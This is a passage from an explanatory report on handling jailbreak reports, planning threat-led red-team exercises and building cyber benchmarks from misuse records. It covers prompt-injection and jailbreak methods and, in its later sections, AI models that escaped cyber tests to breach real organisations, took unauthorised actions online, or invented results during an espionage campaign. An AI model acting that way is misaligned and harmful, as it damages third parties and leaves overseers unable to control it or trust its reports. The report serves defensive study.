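Even this interval is too narrow if many of the conversations are near copies. Dziemian and colleagues found a set of 63 almost identical successful attacks, all from one participant. If A's collection is similarly repetitive, B learns much less from its 40 attempts than it would from 40 independent ones.

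### How many attempts are enough

An attack that fails several times in a row may still work occasionally, so a few failures are not enough reason to drop it. Suppose B tries one of A's attacks 10 times and it fails every time (again invented). To find the highest success rate reasonably compatible with this result, B solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.26. B can therefore rule out only success rates above 26% with 95% confidence. An attack that works 5% of the time would fail all ten attempts in 60% of such tests. B would need 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit down to 5%.

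The calculation assumes the attempts are independent, so B should start a new conversation each time and leave the model's normal randomness on. Otherwise, B may be recording the same reply ten times.

Low success rates still matter because attackers can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* (late 2025) gave success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred, on a benchmark of strong attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives lower rates for newer models: 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

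If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate. The measured rate is probably lower because some combinations of attack and task are much easier than others, and repeating a hard one achieves little. B will therefore usually learn more by trying several variants of A's attack than by running one version 59 times.

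### Grouping attacks and rating severity

B next needs to know whether the report describes a new weakness or another example of a known one. Software security has two public lists for this purpose. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) numbers each individual flaw in a particular product, and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes the general types of mistake behind such flaws. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar division for AI vulnerabilities that nobody knows how to patch, with the general attack as a class and each implementation as a separate vulnerability.

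Public labels for AI attacks are broad. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), which describes an automated testing system, labels its findings with categories from public frameworks such as MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One of these categories is direct prompt injection. That label helps two companies recognise that they are discussing the same general problem, but hundreds of quite different attacks could share it.

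B will need to define its own, narrower attack families. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label and cluster the attacks in their competition, then checked the results by hand and settled on 27 strategies. B can also check whether a defence it built against a known family stops the new attack. If the defence doesn't stop it, B shouldn't file the report as a duplicate, even if the wording looks similar.

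Severity depends on the harm the attack makes possible, how reliably it works, how much skill or money it takes, and how many different requests it works for. A jailbreak that produces detailed help with a pathogen 2% of the time is more serious than one that produces rude jokes 90% of the time.

The attacker's cost can be measured. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates varied more than a hundredfold. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many forbidden requests) costing less than an estimated $14,000. If A's report describes a cheap way to do what had cost thousands of dollars, B should treat it as urgent even if the success rate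 is modest.

### Choosing what to do

If an attack gets serious help from the live product, B should fix the vulnerability immediately. B can build the test later, but should set aside some of A's conversations for it before training on the rest.

A red-teaming brief makes sense when the attack fails but comes close, or when B suspects that the written examples show only part of the weakness. In the invented case of 6 successes in 40, B would probably want both a fix and a red team, since skilled testers may raise the 15% success rate considerably. An attack makes a good benchmark item if B can run it the same way each time and grade the outcome by a clear rule. It doesn't have to succeed against the current model, because B may want to know whether a later model is vulnerable.

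Often the right decision is not to build a test. The attack may belong to a family B already tests thoroughly, or it may not enable any significant harm. B should still record the report and the number of attempts it made, so that it can reopen the case when the model changes.

It must be easy for a team to decide not to act on a report, because low-value reports can crowd out serious ones. That is one reason the Frontier Model Forum keeps its scope narrow. Automation makes low-value reports easy to produce. The system described in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* generated 674 attacks in one assessment of Meta's Llama Scout, with an 85% success rate. Even requests it sent without any disguise succeeded 80% of the time, so many of these attacks show little beyond the weakness of that model's safeguards.

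Suppose, with invented numbers, that B receives 500 reports in a month, 5 of them serious, and its staff can check 100 properly. If they choose at random, they will find one serious report on average. Now suppose a quick screen, based on possible harm and the strength of the source model, keeps 4 of the 5 serious reports and a tenth of the others. The staff then have about 54 reports to check and will find four serious ones. They should use the remaining time to check a sample of the rejected reports, which is the only way to learn what kind of serious report the screen misses.

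Guarding against one error makes the other more likely, because every extra attempt on one report uses time that B could spend on another. A reasonable compromise is to give every plausible report a few automated attempts and save the long runs for attacks that would do serious harm even if they worked only occasionally.

### Reports from outside researchers

Many reports will come from people who don't work for the developers. In software security, such reports are handled through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher tells the company privately, the company gets an agreed period to fix the flaw, and the researcher then publishes. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can notify all of them.

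This procedure doesn't fit AI flaws well because there may be no fix to wait for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine that existing disclosure mechanisms don't suit AI agents, whose failures often leave "no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". Sinha and colleagues would rather adapt the existing system than build separate disclosure centres for AI. They point out that software security already involves flaws that can't be fully repaired, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Companies respond by blocking the known exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence. For AI, Sinha and colleagues expect longer waits before publication and coordination among more parties.

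Adapting the existing system seems the better choice, since a researcher with a new jailbreak, like one with a software bug, needs somewhere to send it, an acknowledgement and a publication date. It would be more realistic to base that date on whether the affected developers have blocked the reported version and how much harm publication could still do, since it can't depend on a complete repair.

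Dziemian and colleagues had to make this decision for thousands of attacks at once. They published only 95, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. The testers of CT0 later replayed these attacks. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and only the British and American government institutes received everything. This division was cautious, but it means a developer wouldn't receive the attacks found on a rival's more robust closed model, which are the most likely to work on its own models. The Forum's members can fill that gap by passing such attacks to each other.

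## Designing a red-teaming exercise from threat information

Company B knows that company A's jailbreak works on B's product about 15% of the time (6 of 40 attempts, in this invented example). It doesn't know how often the jailbreak would work after someone spent two weeks improving it, or whether that person would find an easier way to break the safeguards. A red team can find out, starting from A's report. Banks have built tests from information about real attackers for more than ten years, and B could use much of their procedure.

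### Threat-led testing in finance

The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, a specialist company first works out which criminals and state-linked hackers are likely to attack a particular bank, and how they have attacked similar ones. It turns this intelligence into a few scenarios, which a red team then acts out against the bank's live systems, usually for about three months. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so it also shows whether the security staff notice an intruder. Afterwards the red team and the defenders go through each step together, and the bank writes a plan for fixing what went wrong. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that regulators select to take such a test at least every three years.

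Most of this carries over to AI. B can ask one group to study attackers and write the scenarios, and another to carry them out, so that the red team doesn't pick scenarios that suit the techniques it already knows. B can also test its live product without telling the staff who watch for misuse. AI red teams have rarely been so methodical. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming, none of which reported a stage where the testers and their host agreed on goals, scope and rules before the test.

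But B has less threat intelligence than a bank, which can study decades of break-ins, while B has a few years of misuse records at most. For the worst harms, such as a pathogen made with a chatbot's help, B may have no real case to base a scenario on. It then has to rely on expert judgement and should say so in the scenario. B also has more trouble measuring damage. A red team that reaches a bank's payment system has shown a serious weakness, but the victims in B's scenarios are mostly third parties, so B has to judge how much its model's reply would have helped someone to hurt them.

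### Choosing an actor, a harm and a scenario

Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. They describe each exercise by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact. A's jailbreak report covers only the techniques and the weakness, so B has to find the actor and the impact elsewhere, such as in a shared threat report, its own misuse records or the reports that Google and Anthropic publish. Without knowing the actor and the impact, the testers might spend two weeks on a minor harm, such as using the jailbreak to produce insults.

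In the worked example, B's records show that several accounts apparently linked to a ransomware gang have asked about hospital software. B writes the following scenario (all details of the exercise are invented):

| Part of the scenario | B's choice |
|---|---|
| Actor | A gang member who can run other people's hacking tools but can't write new ones |
| Harm | The gang breaks into a regional hospital and locks its patient records |
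| Resources | Ordinary paid accounts, $5,000 and two weeks |
| Knowledge | Has heard of A's jailbreak, but knows nothing about how B's filters work |
| System | B's coding assistant, as customers use it |

Each of these choices affects what the testers may do. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, ask what attackers want, how many there are, how much computing power they have, whether they know which model they are talking to, and whether they can keep trying. They point out that someone attacking a commercial product can't send unlimited queries, because the developer may ban the account or fix the weakness. Someone who has downloaded an open model faces no such limit and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An exercise on an open model should therefore let the testers retrain it.

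The gang member in the scenario will probably start with simple methods, so the testers should too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based attacks, which take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model.

B should first check that its model could do the harm at all. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a small model that can't read certain encodings, so testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste time. Likewise, if B's model can't help with a hospital intrusion even with its safeguards off, B should choose another harm.

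### Testing the product that customers use

An attacker can exploit a weakness in the model or in the filters, tools, account checks and ordinary software around it. In one of Microsoft's exercises, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same instructions arrived in an image. In another, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component separate from the AI model.

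A model's surroundings can also make it look much safer. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, which CyberScoop quotes, found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the software and system instructions that ChatGPT uses in production. That is OpenAI's own figure, and "can" implies that the drop isn't always so large. Still, it shows that B could badly misjudge either the bare model or its product by testing only the other.

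Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards in a realistic setting and also one at a time, since a strong safeguard can hide a weak one. Suppose B has two filters that each stop 90 of 100 attacks (invented numbers). About one attack gets past both if the filters fail independently, but ten do if both miss the same attacks, in which case the second filter adds nothing. B needs to run the attacks against each filter alone, as well as against both together, to tell which is true.

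B therefore runs the main exercise on the finished product. It then replays the most successful attacks with one safeguard switched off at a time.

### How much access testers should have

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-offs in choosing which version of a model to test. Testers who get an early model without safeguards can find dangerous abilities while there is still time to change the training, but their results may be out of date by launch. Testing the released product shows them exactly what an attacker would see, but attackers already have access to it by then.

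Government testers have had some of the deepest access. In September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks. Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of the filters, models with protection ranging from none to full, documents on known weaknesses, and the score the filter gave each attempt. Testers can use the scores to identify blocked attacks that came close and are worth improving.

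The testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic says it restructured its safeguards in response to one of them, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. The testers also built an automated system that improved a fairly weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. B therefore has good reason to take A's report seriously, even though the attack works only 15% of the time.

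OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for tests of its safeguards against biological misuse. UK AISI received unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The two teams met about once a week while OpenAI fixed the problems and UK AISI tested again.

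CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two conventional software flaws that it at first thought an attacker couldn't exploit. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. Testers who looked only at the model, or only at the software, could easily have missed the combined attack.

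These are the companies' own reports, and neither gives success rates from before and after the fixes. OpenAI does report that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger afterward. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

Deep access makes weaknesses easier to find, but the results are weaker evidence of what an outsider could do today. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without UK AISI's advantages. B can record which privileges each finding depended on, then ask a tester with an ordinary account to try to repeat it. In the example, B leaves account bans off to save the testers time but counts every warning that would have contributed to a ban.

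Developers can also withdraw access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI would not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 until after its release. UK AISI can still find problems then, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before anyone uses the model.

### Directed and open exploration

A's report points B's testers to a weakness that certainly exists, but it may also keep them from looking for others. A US government experiment published in January 2025 shows how much a test of known attacks can miss.

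CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test of indirect prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public benchmark from ETH Zurich in which an agent does office tasks, travel bookings or banking. The agent ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

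The new attacks also worked in the other three AgentDojo settings, so their success didn't depend on a quirk of the office tasks. The result covers only one model from 2024, and the exact gap would differ for another. But a developer who ran only the old attacks would have concluded that the new model was fairly safe.

Newer models are harder to hijack, but people who keep trying still succeed. In the first Gray Swan competition, participants got nearly all the agents to carry out most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. CAISI reports that in the second, participants successfully attacked every model at least once. More capable models weren't consistently more robust.

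Both competitions told participants what to make the agent do and let them decide how. B can do the same by assigning testers a harm and leaving the method open. Some testers should have no assigned harm. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. A tester working from a list of known attacks would have been unlikely to look for that.

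B has six testers for two 40-hour weeks, or 480 hours. That is a modest exercise, since OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. A sensible starting point would be to spend half the hours on A's attack, a third on the same harm by any method, and a sixth on free exploration:

| Task | Testers | Hours | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve A's attack | 3 | 240 | The scenario, A's report and the filter scores |
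| Cause the same harm by any method | 2 | 160 | The scenario only |
| Explore freely | 1 | 80 | A description of the product |

A's attack gets the largest share because B already knows it works and needs to know how dangerous it could become before choosing a fix. The two testers who have only the scenario provide a check on A's report. If they find the same weakness by themselves, real attackers probably will too. They should work separately so B can compare what each finds.

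This arrangement also helps with confidentiality. The Forum's agreement restricts who may see a shared report, so B assigns its own safety staff to the attack A reported and hires outside specialists for the rest.

There is no good evidence for an exact split, so B has to watch for signs that its own split is wrong. During the exercise, it can compare what each group has found in the last few days. If the testers working on A's attack have stopped making progress while the others still find serious problems, B should move people from the first group to the second. A slower but better check is to look at the weaknesses attackers and outside researchers find after the exercise. If most of them belong to families that no report had mentioned, B needs more open exploration. If most are variants of reported attacks, the directed testers missed them and need more time or skill.

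Microsoft's free testing tool, PyRIT, can automatically generate many variations of a known attack and score the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues say PyRIT has let their team cover more risks, but they still rely on people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. If software can do much of the work on A's attack, B's testers can spend more time on the other groups.

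### Briefing the testers and deciding when to stop

Testers need to know what the product does, which safeguards it has (if their task allows this), what is off limits and how to record their work. Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to save the full prompts and replies, name the type of problem, rate its severity and explain the rating. These records later help other staff build automated tests.

The rules should also protect the testers. Sinha and colleagues recommend following the standard cybersecurity practice of written rules of engagement, which set the scope, the legal protection for testers and what they may publish. Ahmad and colleagues warn that reading harmful material for weeks can cause psychological harm, and that outside testers may profit from seeing an unreleased model. B's contracts should therefore offer testers support and ban them from using what they learn commercially.

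B should define success before the exercise starts, because testers who have worked for two weeks will be tempted to count doubtful cases. B decides to record whether the model broke B's policy, which software can usually judge. It also records whether the reply would have saved the gang member at least a day's work compared with an ordinary web search. A security specialist has to judge the time saved, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found language models unreliable as judges in specialised fields such as cybersecurity.

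B should report the results for each type of harm as well as overall. CAISI tried to make its hijacked agent do five tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57%, rising to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. Neither average shows which tasks succeeded, and running a malicious program is far more serious than sending a harmless email.

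B also needs rules for stopping tests and handling urgent findings. Testers should stop once they have shown that the model will give dangerous help, because obtaining complete instructions would create an information hazard and prove little more. If a tester finds a flaw that attackers could use against current customers, B should begin fixing it that day. If an AI agent reaches a real system outside the exercise, someone must have the authority to shut the test down immediately, without first finding out what happened.

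### Keeping the test contained

An attack in 2026 showed why the last rule matters. The OpenAI models that escaped and attacked Hugging Face were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop.

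OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own cyber evaluations, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic's Claude AI hacks three companies without authorization*. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the start of the review to 23 July, two days after OpenAI's post. Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations that day. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first of them in April, so evidence had been in its records for about three months before the review. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure and encourages other developers to carry out similar reviews.

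Meta and Google later disclosed breaches during their own tests too, but the timing alone doesn't show that either followed OpenAI's or Anthropic's example.

Anthropic's failures had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. Mexico Business News reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access open, and that Claude mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The same Anthropic post mentions another incident, which UK AISI reported on 4 August. UK AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

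Better network isolation would have helped in the first two cases but not in the third, where the testers wanted the model to be online. In that case, B would need to watch what the model does and limit which outside systems it can reach. When a contractor runs the environment, B and the contractor should agree in writing on who is responsible for closing the network. B should also check for itself that the network is closed, both before the test and after any change.

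OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the changes OpenAI chose to make. OpenAI is adding network and access protections across its research systems, using several layers of defence to confine the programs that models run, and testing that security automatically and regularly. It is also improving its alerts, monitoring the models' written reasoning and centralising its response to incidents. Centralising the response is most relevant to the June warning, when the people who received an alert let the test continue.

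Monitoring has to cover every run, because breaches are rare. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in Willison (2026), the three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had checked a random sample of 1,000 runs, it would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Software can review every run instead of a sample. OpenAI tested its automatic review system on some of the runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to CyberScoop. A developer can keep this kind of monitoring on even when it reduces a model's safeguards for a test.

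Outside reviewers have examined only part of what happened. OpenAI commissioned two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the June warning. Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR.

### What B's exercise finds

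B isolates its test environment, confirms that no real hospital system is reachable and runs the exercise. The three testers working on A's attack develop a stronger version and try it on 40 forbidden requests they hadn't used for practice. The model breaks B's policy on 18 of them, or 45%. The 95% Wilson interval is about 31% to 60%, so the attack is clearly more dangerous than the 15% in B's first check suggested. The specialist judges that 7 of the 18 replies would have saved the gang member a day's work.

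B had left account bans off, so it has to estimate whether they would have stopped this attacker. Developing the attack set off 310 warnings, and B normally bans an account after 10, so the gang would have needed about 31 accounts. At $20 each, the accounts would have cost $620, well within the scenario's budget of $5,000. The bans would have slowed the gang down without stopping it. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that since no system is unbreakable, the aim should be to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. B's defences do not yet achieve this.

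The two testers who had only the scenario find four and three weaknesses, one of which they have in common. That makes six different weaknesses, and B can use the overlap to estimate how many more there are. Ecologists count animals in a similar way, by seeing how many from one catch turn up again in the next. With a and b as the two testers' totals and c as the number they share, a standard estimate for small samples is:

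(a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1

This gives 5 × 4 / 2 − 1 = 9, so about three weaknesses may remain undiscovered. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It is also likely to be too low, because both testers will tend to find the same easy weaknesses. If they had found none in common, the estimate would have been 19, a strong sign that B needed more time for open exploration.

Neither of these testers finds A's weakness, so it may be less obvious to an outsider than B had feared. In less than 80 hours, the tester who was exploring freely finds a flaw as serious as anything in A's report: files uploaded to the assistant never pass through the input filter.

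B reviews how the hours were spent and finds that the testers working on A's attack reached a 40% success rate after 90 hours, while the remaining 150 hours raised it only to 45%. B should have moved one of them to another task in the second week, and it plans to do so next time unless the testers' results are still improving.

Finally, B updates its threat model. It had assumed the gang would need a long conversation to get help, but an uploaded file is quicker, so B fixes the file problem first. It also lowers its estimate of how much effort an attack takes and starts searching its misuse records for accounts that have already used either method. After the fixes, the testers try both attacks again, because a filter that blocks the exact conversations they recorded may still miss a slightly different one. B also sends A the stronger version of the jailbreak, since A may have trained its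 own model to refuse only the original.

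## Building a capability benchmark from records of misuse

Company B's red team found out how far one ransomware gang could get with B's coding assistant in two weeks. B also wants to know whether each new version of its model would make such gangs more dangerous. It can't hire six testers for every version, so it needs an automated benchmark of hacking tasks, run with the model's safeguards off.

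Choosing the tasks is the hard part, because a model can get better at most of the things hackers do and still give them little extra help. Records of misuse can guide the choice, because when B's monitoring catches a hacker, B can read what the hacker asked for.

### Attack chains and bottlenecks

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. A bottleneck is a step whose cost or difficulty limits the attacker. Suppose an attack on a hospital takes a skilled person 100 days, and B has recorded 300 requests from people planning something similar (all numbers invented):

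| Step | Days of work | Requests in B's records |
|---|---|---|
| Research the hospital | 5 | 240 |
| Build the malicious program | 60 | 30 |
| Get it into the hospital | 5 | 15 |
| Spread through the network | 20 | 9 |
| Lock the patient records | 10 | 6 |

If B's model makes it ten times faster to get the program into the hospital, the attack takes 95.5 days instead of 100. If the model makes it ten times faster to build the program, the attack takes 46 days. In general, when a step takes up a share f of the work and a model speeds it up s times, the new total as a fraction of the old one is:

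1 − f + f/s

The bottleneck also changes once the model has sped up the building step. Spreading through the network then takes 20 of the remaining 46 days, so B should watch that step next.

The number of requests is a poor guide to any of this. If B divided 50 test tasks in proportion to requests, 40 would be about researching hospitals, even though that research is only 5% of the work. If B divided them in proportion to days of work instead, 30 would be about building malicious programs.

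For some attackers, the chance of success matters more than the time an attack takes. The gang member in B's red-team scenario can't write new hacking tools, so 60 days wouldn't be enough for him. Suppose he has a 5% chance of building the program and a 90% chance at each of the other four steps. If the steps are independent and he gets one try at each, he completes the attack about 3% of the time. Raising his chance at one of the easy steps to 99% barely changes that figure, but raising his chance of building the program to 50% brings it to 33%.

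### From 12,000 records to 50 challenges

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind built a benchmark from records of misuse. The researchers started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Their data on misuse of Gemini, Google's model, covered known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. Groups of this skilled and persistent kind often work for governments. They asked for help with tasks such as researching published software flaws, writing more convincing fraudulent emails and moving data out of hacked Gmail accounts.

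The researchers combined these records with a public database of major cyber incidents and with breach investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. They chose seven typical attack chains according to how common each was, how much damage it did and how much AI might help. These were phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of attacking websites, and zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Rodriguez and colleagues compare the selection to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. By repeatedly estimating the cost of the same attacks, they hope to see whether AI is making them cheaper.

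To find the bottlenecks, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources needed to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. They made an estimate for each of the seven phases in a standard model of cyberattacks from the defence company Lockheed Martin. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

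| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Builds or adapts the malicious software | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to run it | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% |
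| Command and control | Directs the hacked machines remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, changes or destroys data | 5 | 18% |

These estimates are fragile. Including SolarWinds in the sample raises the average cost of the last phase from $16,500 to $525,000. The experts also assumed that each attacker had the skill of a median security specialist at Google, but a novice could get stuck on a step that such a specialist would finish in an afternoon.

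The team then picked 50 challenges from an unpublished library belonging to the security company Pattern Labs. The misuse records therefore influenced which skills the benchmark tests, but the tasks aren't copied from attackers' requests. So B could build a similar benchmark without putting a real attacker's plans, or a competitor's confidential report, into the test.

Each challenge was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to find a piece of text (the "flag") hidden in a practice system, using at most 30 commands. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy, 4 of 28 medium and 1 of 12 hard. It often mistyped commands or kept trying small variations of a plan that wasn't working.

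The model's success rate was 40% on staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. Those percentages are consistent with 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which would add up to all 50 challenges and all 11 successes. The ranking is uncertain because the groups are so small. For example, the 95% Wilson interval for 1 success in 9 is about 2% to 44%. Rodriguez and colleagues list reconnaissance among the neglected phases where AI shows significant potential, but this score only weakly supports that. Their case is stronger for hiding from defenders, which they say earlier tests often overlooked, because the model did best there.

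Their framework calls for measuring how much time and money a model saves at each bottleneck, but they published mostly solve rates, along with a chart of potential savings. To work out an attacker's savings from a solve rate, a tester also needs to know how long the task takes a person, how often the model fails and how much work it takes to notice the failures. The researchers judged that the model could mainly make attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

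### What later models can do

That judgement is now out of date. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) reports that the model solved 11 of what appear to be the same 12 hard challenges. The Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6.

Some of the rise since Gemini 2.0 Flash may come from how Google ran the test. Google made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted a challenge as solved if one attempt worked. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 18% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Gemini 3 Pro also found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges, although Google's experts thought it could probably have solved both challenges properly.

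Google had expected the challenges to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder ones. Each simulates an attack from start to finish, and together they cover all seven chains. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them. This result was an important part of Google's case that the model had not reached the critical capability level for cyberattacks, the point at which Google expects a model to add severe harm. With only the old challenges, on which the model scored nearly perfectly, Google would have had little idea how much more it could do.

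Whole attacks were soon within models' reach. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026. In eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company's network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt, though none had finished it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant further improvement on multi-step attacks in that model, which Anthropic announced in April. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

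Google's assessments have also become less reassuring. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi discusses Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. He notes that the summary of Google's frontier safety assessment "cannot rule out various thresholds", and complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant. A score is easier to interpret when the developer has said in advance which step of which attack it represents.

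### Linking the tests to a threat model

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers find the step in their threat model where AI help would matter most and explicitly match it to a particular evaluation. The paper's list of abilities to check includes finding zero-day flaws, developing complex malware, moving through a network after breaking in, and attacking a well-defended target without human help.

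A benchmark may still match the recorded misuse only loosely. The Forum suggests SWE-bench Verified, for example, which measures whether a model can fix bugs in ordinary software. A high score would be at best indirect evidence that the model could help someone attack a hospital.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to combine several kinds of evidence before deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the usual kinds of test have weaknesses. A capture-the-flag exercise reveals that there is something to find, while a real attacker may spend weeks looking for a way in that doesn't exist. Developers also give their models different tools and instructions, which makes scores hard to compare. Simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, allow longer and more realistic attacks, but they may have no defenders. Question sets can become too easy, and the answers may have been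 in the models' training data.

Newer benchmarks deal with some of these problems. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real devices, databases and networks with their normal protections, and nobody plants a flaw or tells the model where to look. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that frontier systems could alter their malicious code to get past a machine's defences and find flaws the benchmark's designers hadn't included. But if a model finds nothing in a real database, B can't tell whether the model missed a flaw or there was none to find. B probably needs both kinds of test, with planted flaws to measure progress on a known bottleneck and real systems to see whether that skill works outside the exercise.

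### Two cases that would change the test

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The agent carried out most of the campaign, and people stepped in at a few decision points. But the model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the attackers had to check its output. *Sovereign by necessity?* calls this tendency an obstacle to fully autonomous operations.

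Most capture-the-flag tests would miss that obstacle. In Google's 2025 test, a challenge counted as solved if the flag appeared anywhere in the model's commands or output, and the scoring did not penalize false claims. Suppose a model reports 20 stolen passwords and only 4 work. An expert can test all 20 in a few minutes, while a novice may waste days or set off an alarm. B should therefore record the share of the model's claimed discoveries that are real. If that share rises sharply from one version to the next, the model has become more useful to attackers even if it solves no more challenges.

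In the second case, drawn from the misuse that Rodriguez and colleagues recorded, some attackers wanted help after a break-in, for example to find the sensitive documents in a very large collection. B could test this by hiding 20 confidential files among 10,000 ordinary ones on a practice server and measuring how many the model finds and how long it takes. Help with this task may let a small gang rob ten companies in the time it used to take to rob one, but a designer who thought only about hacking skill might leave it out because it requires no hacking.

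Other requests in the same records don't suit an automated benchmark. For example, attackers asked for more persuasive fraudulent emails, but software can't reliably judge whether an email would fool its recipient. Measuring that would require a study with human participants.

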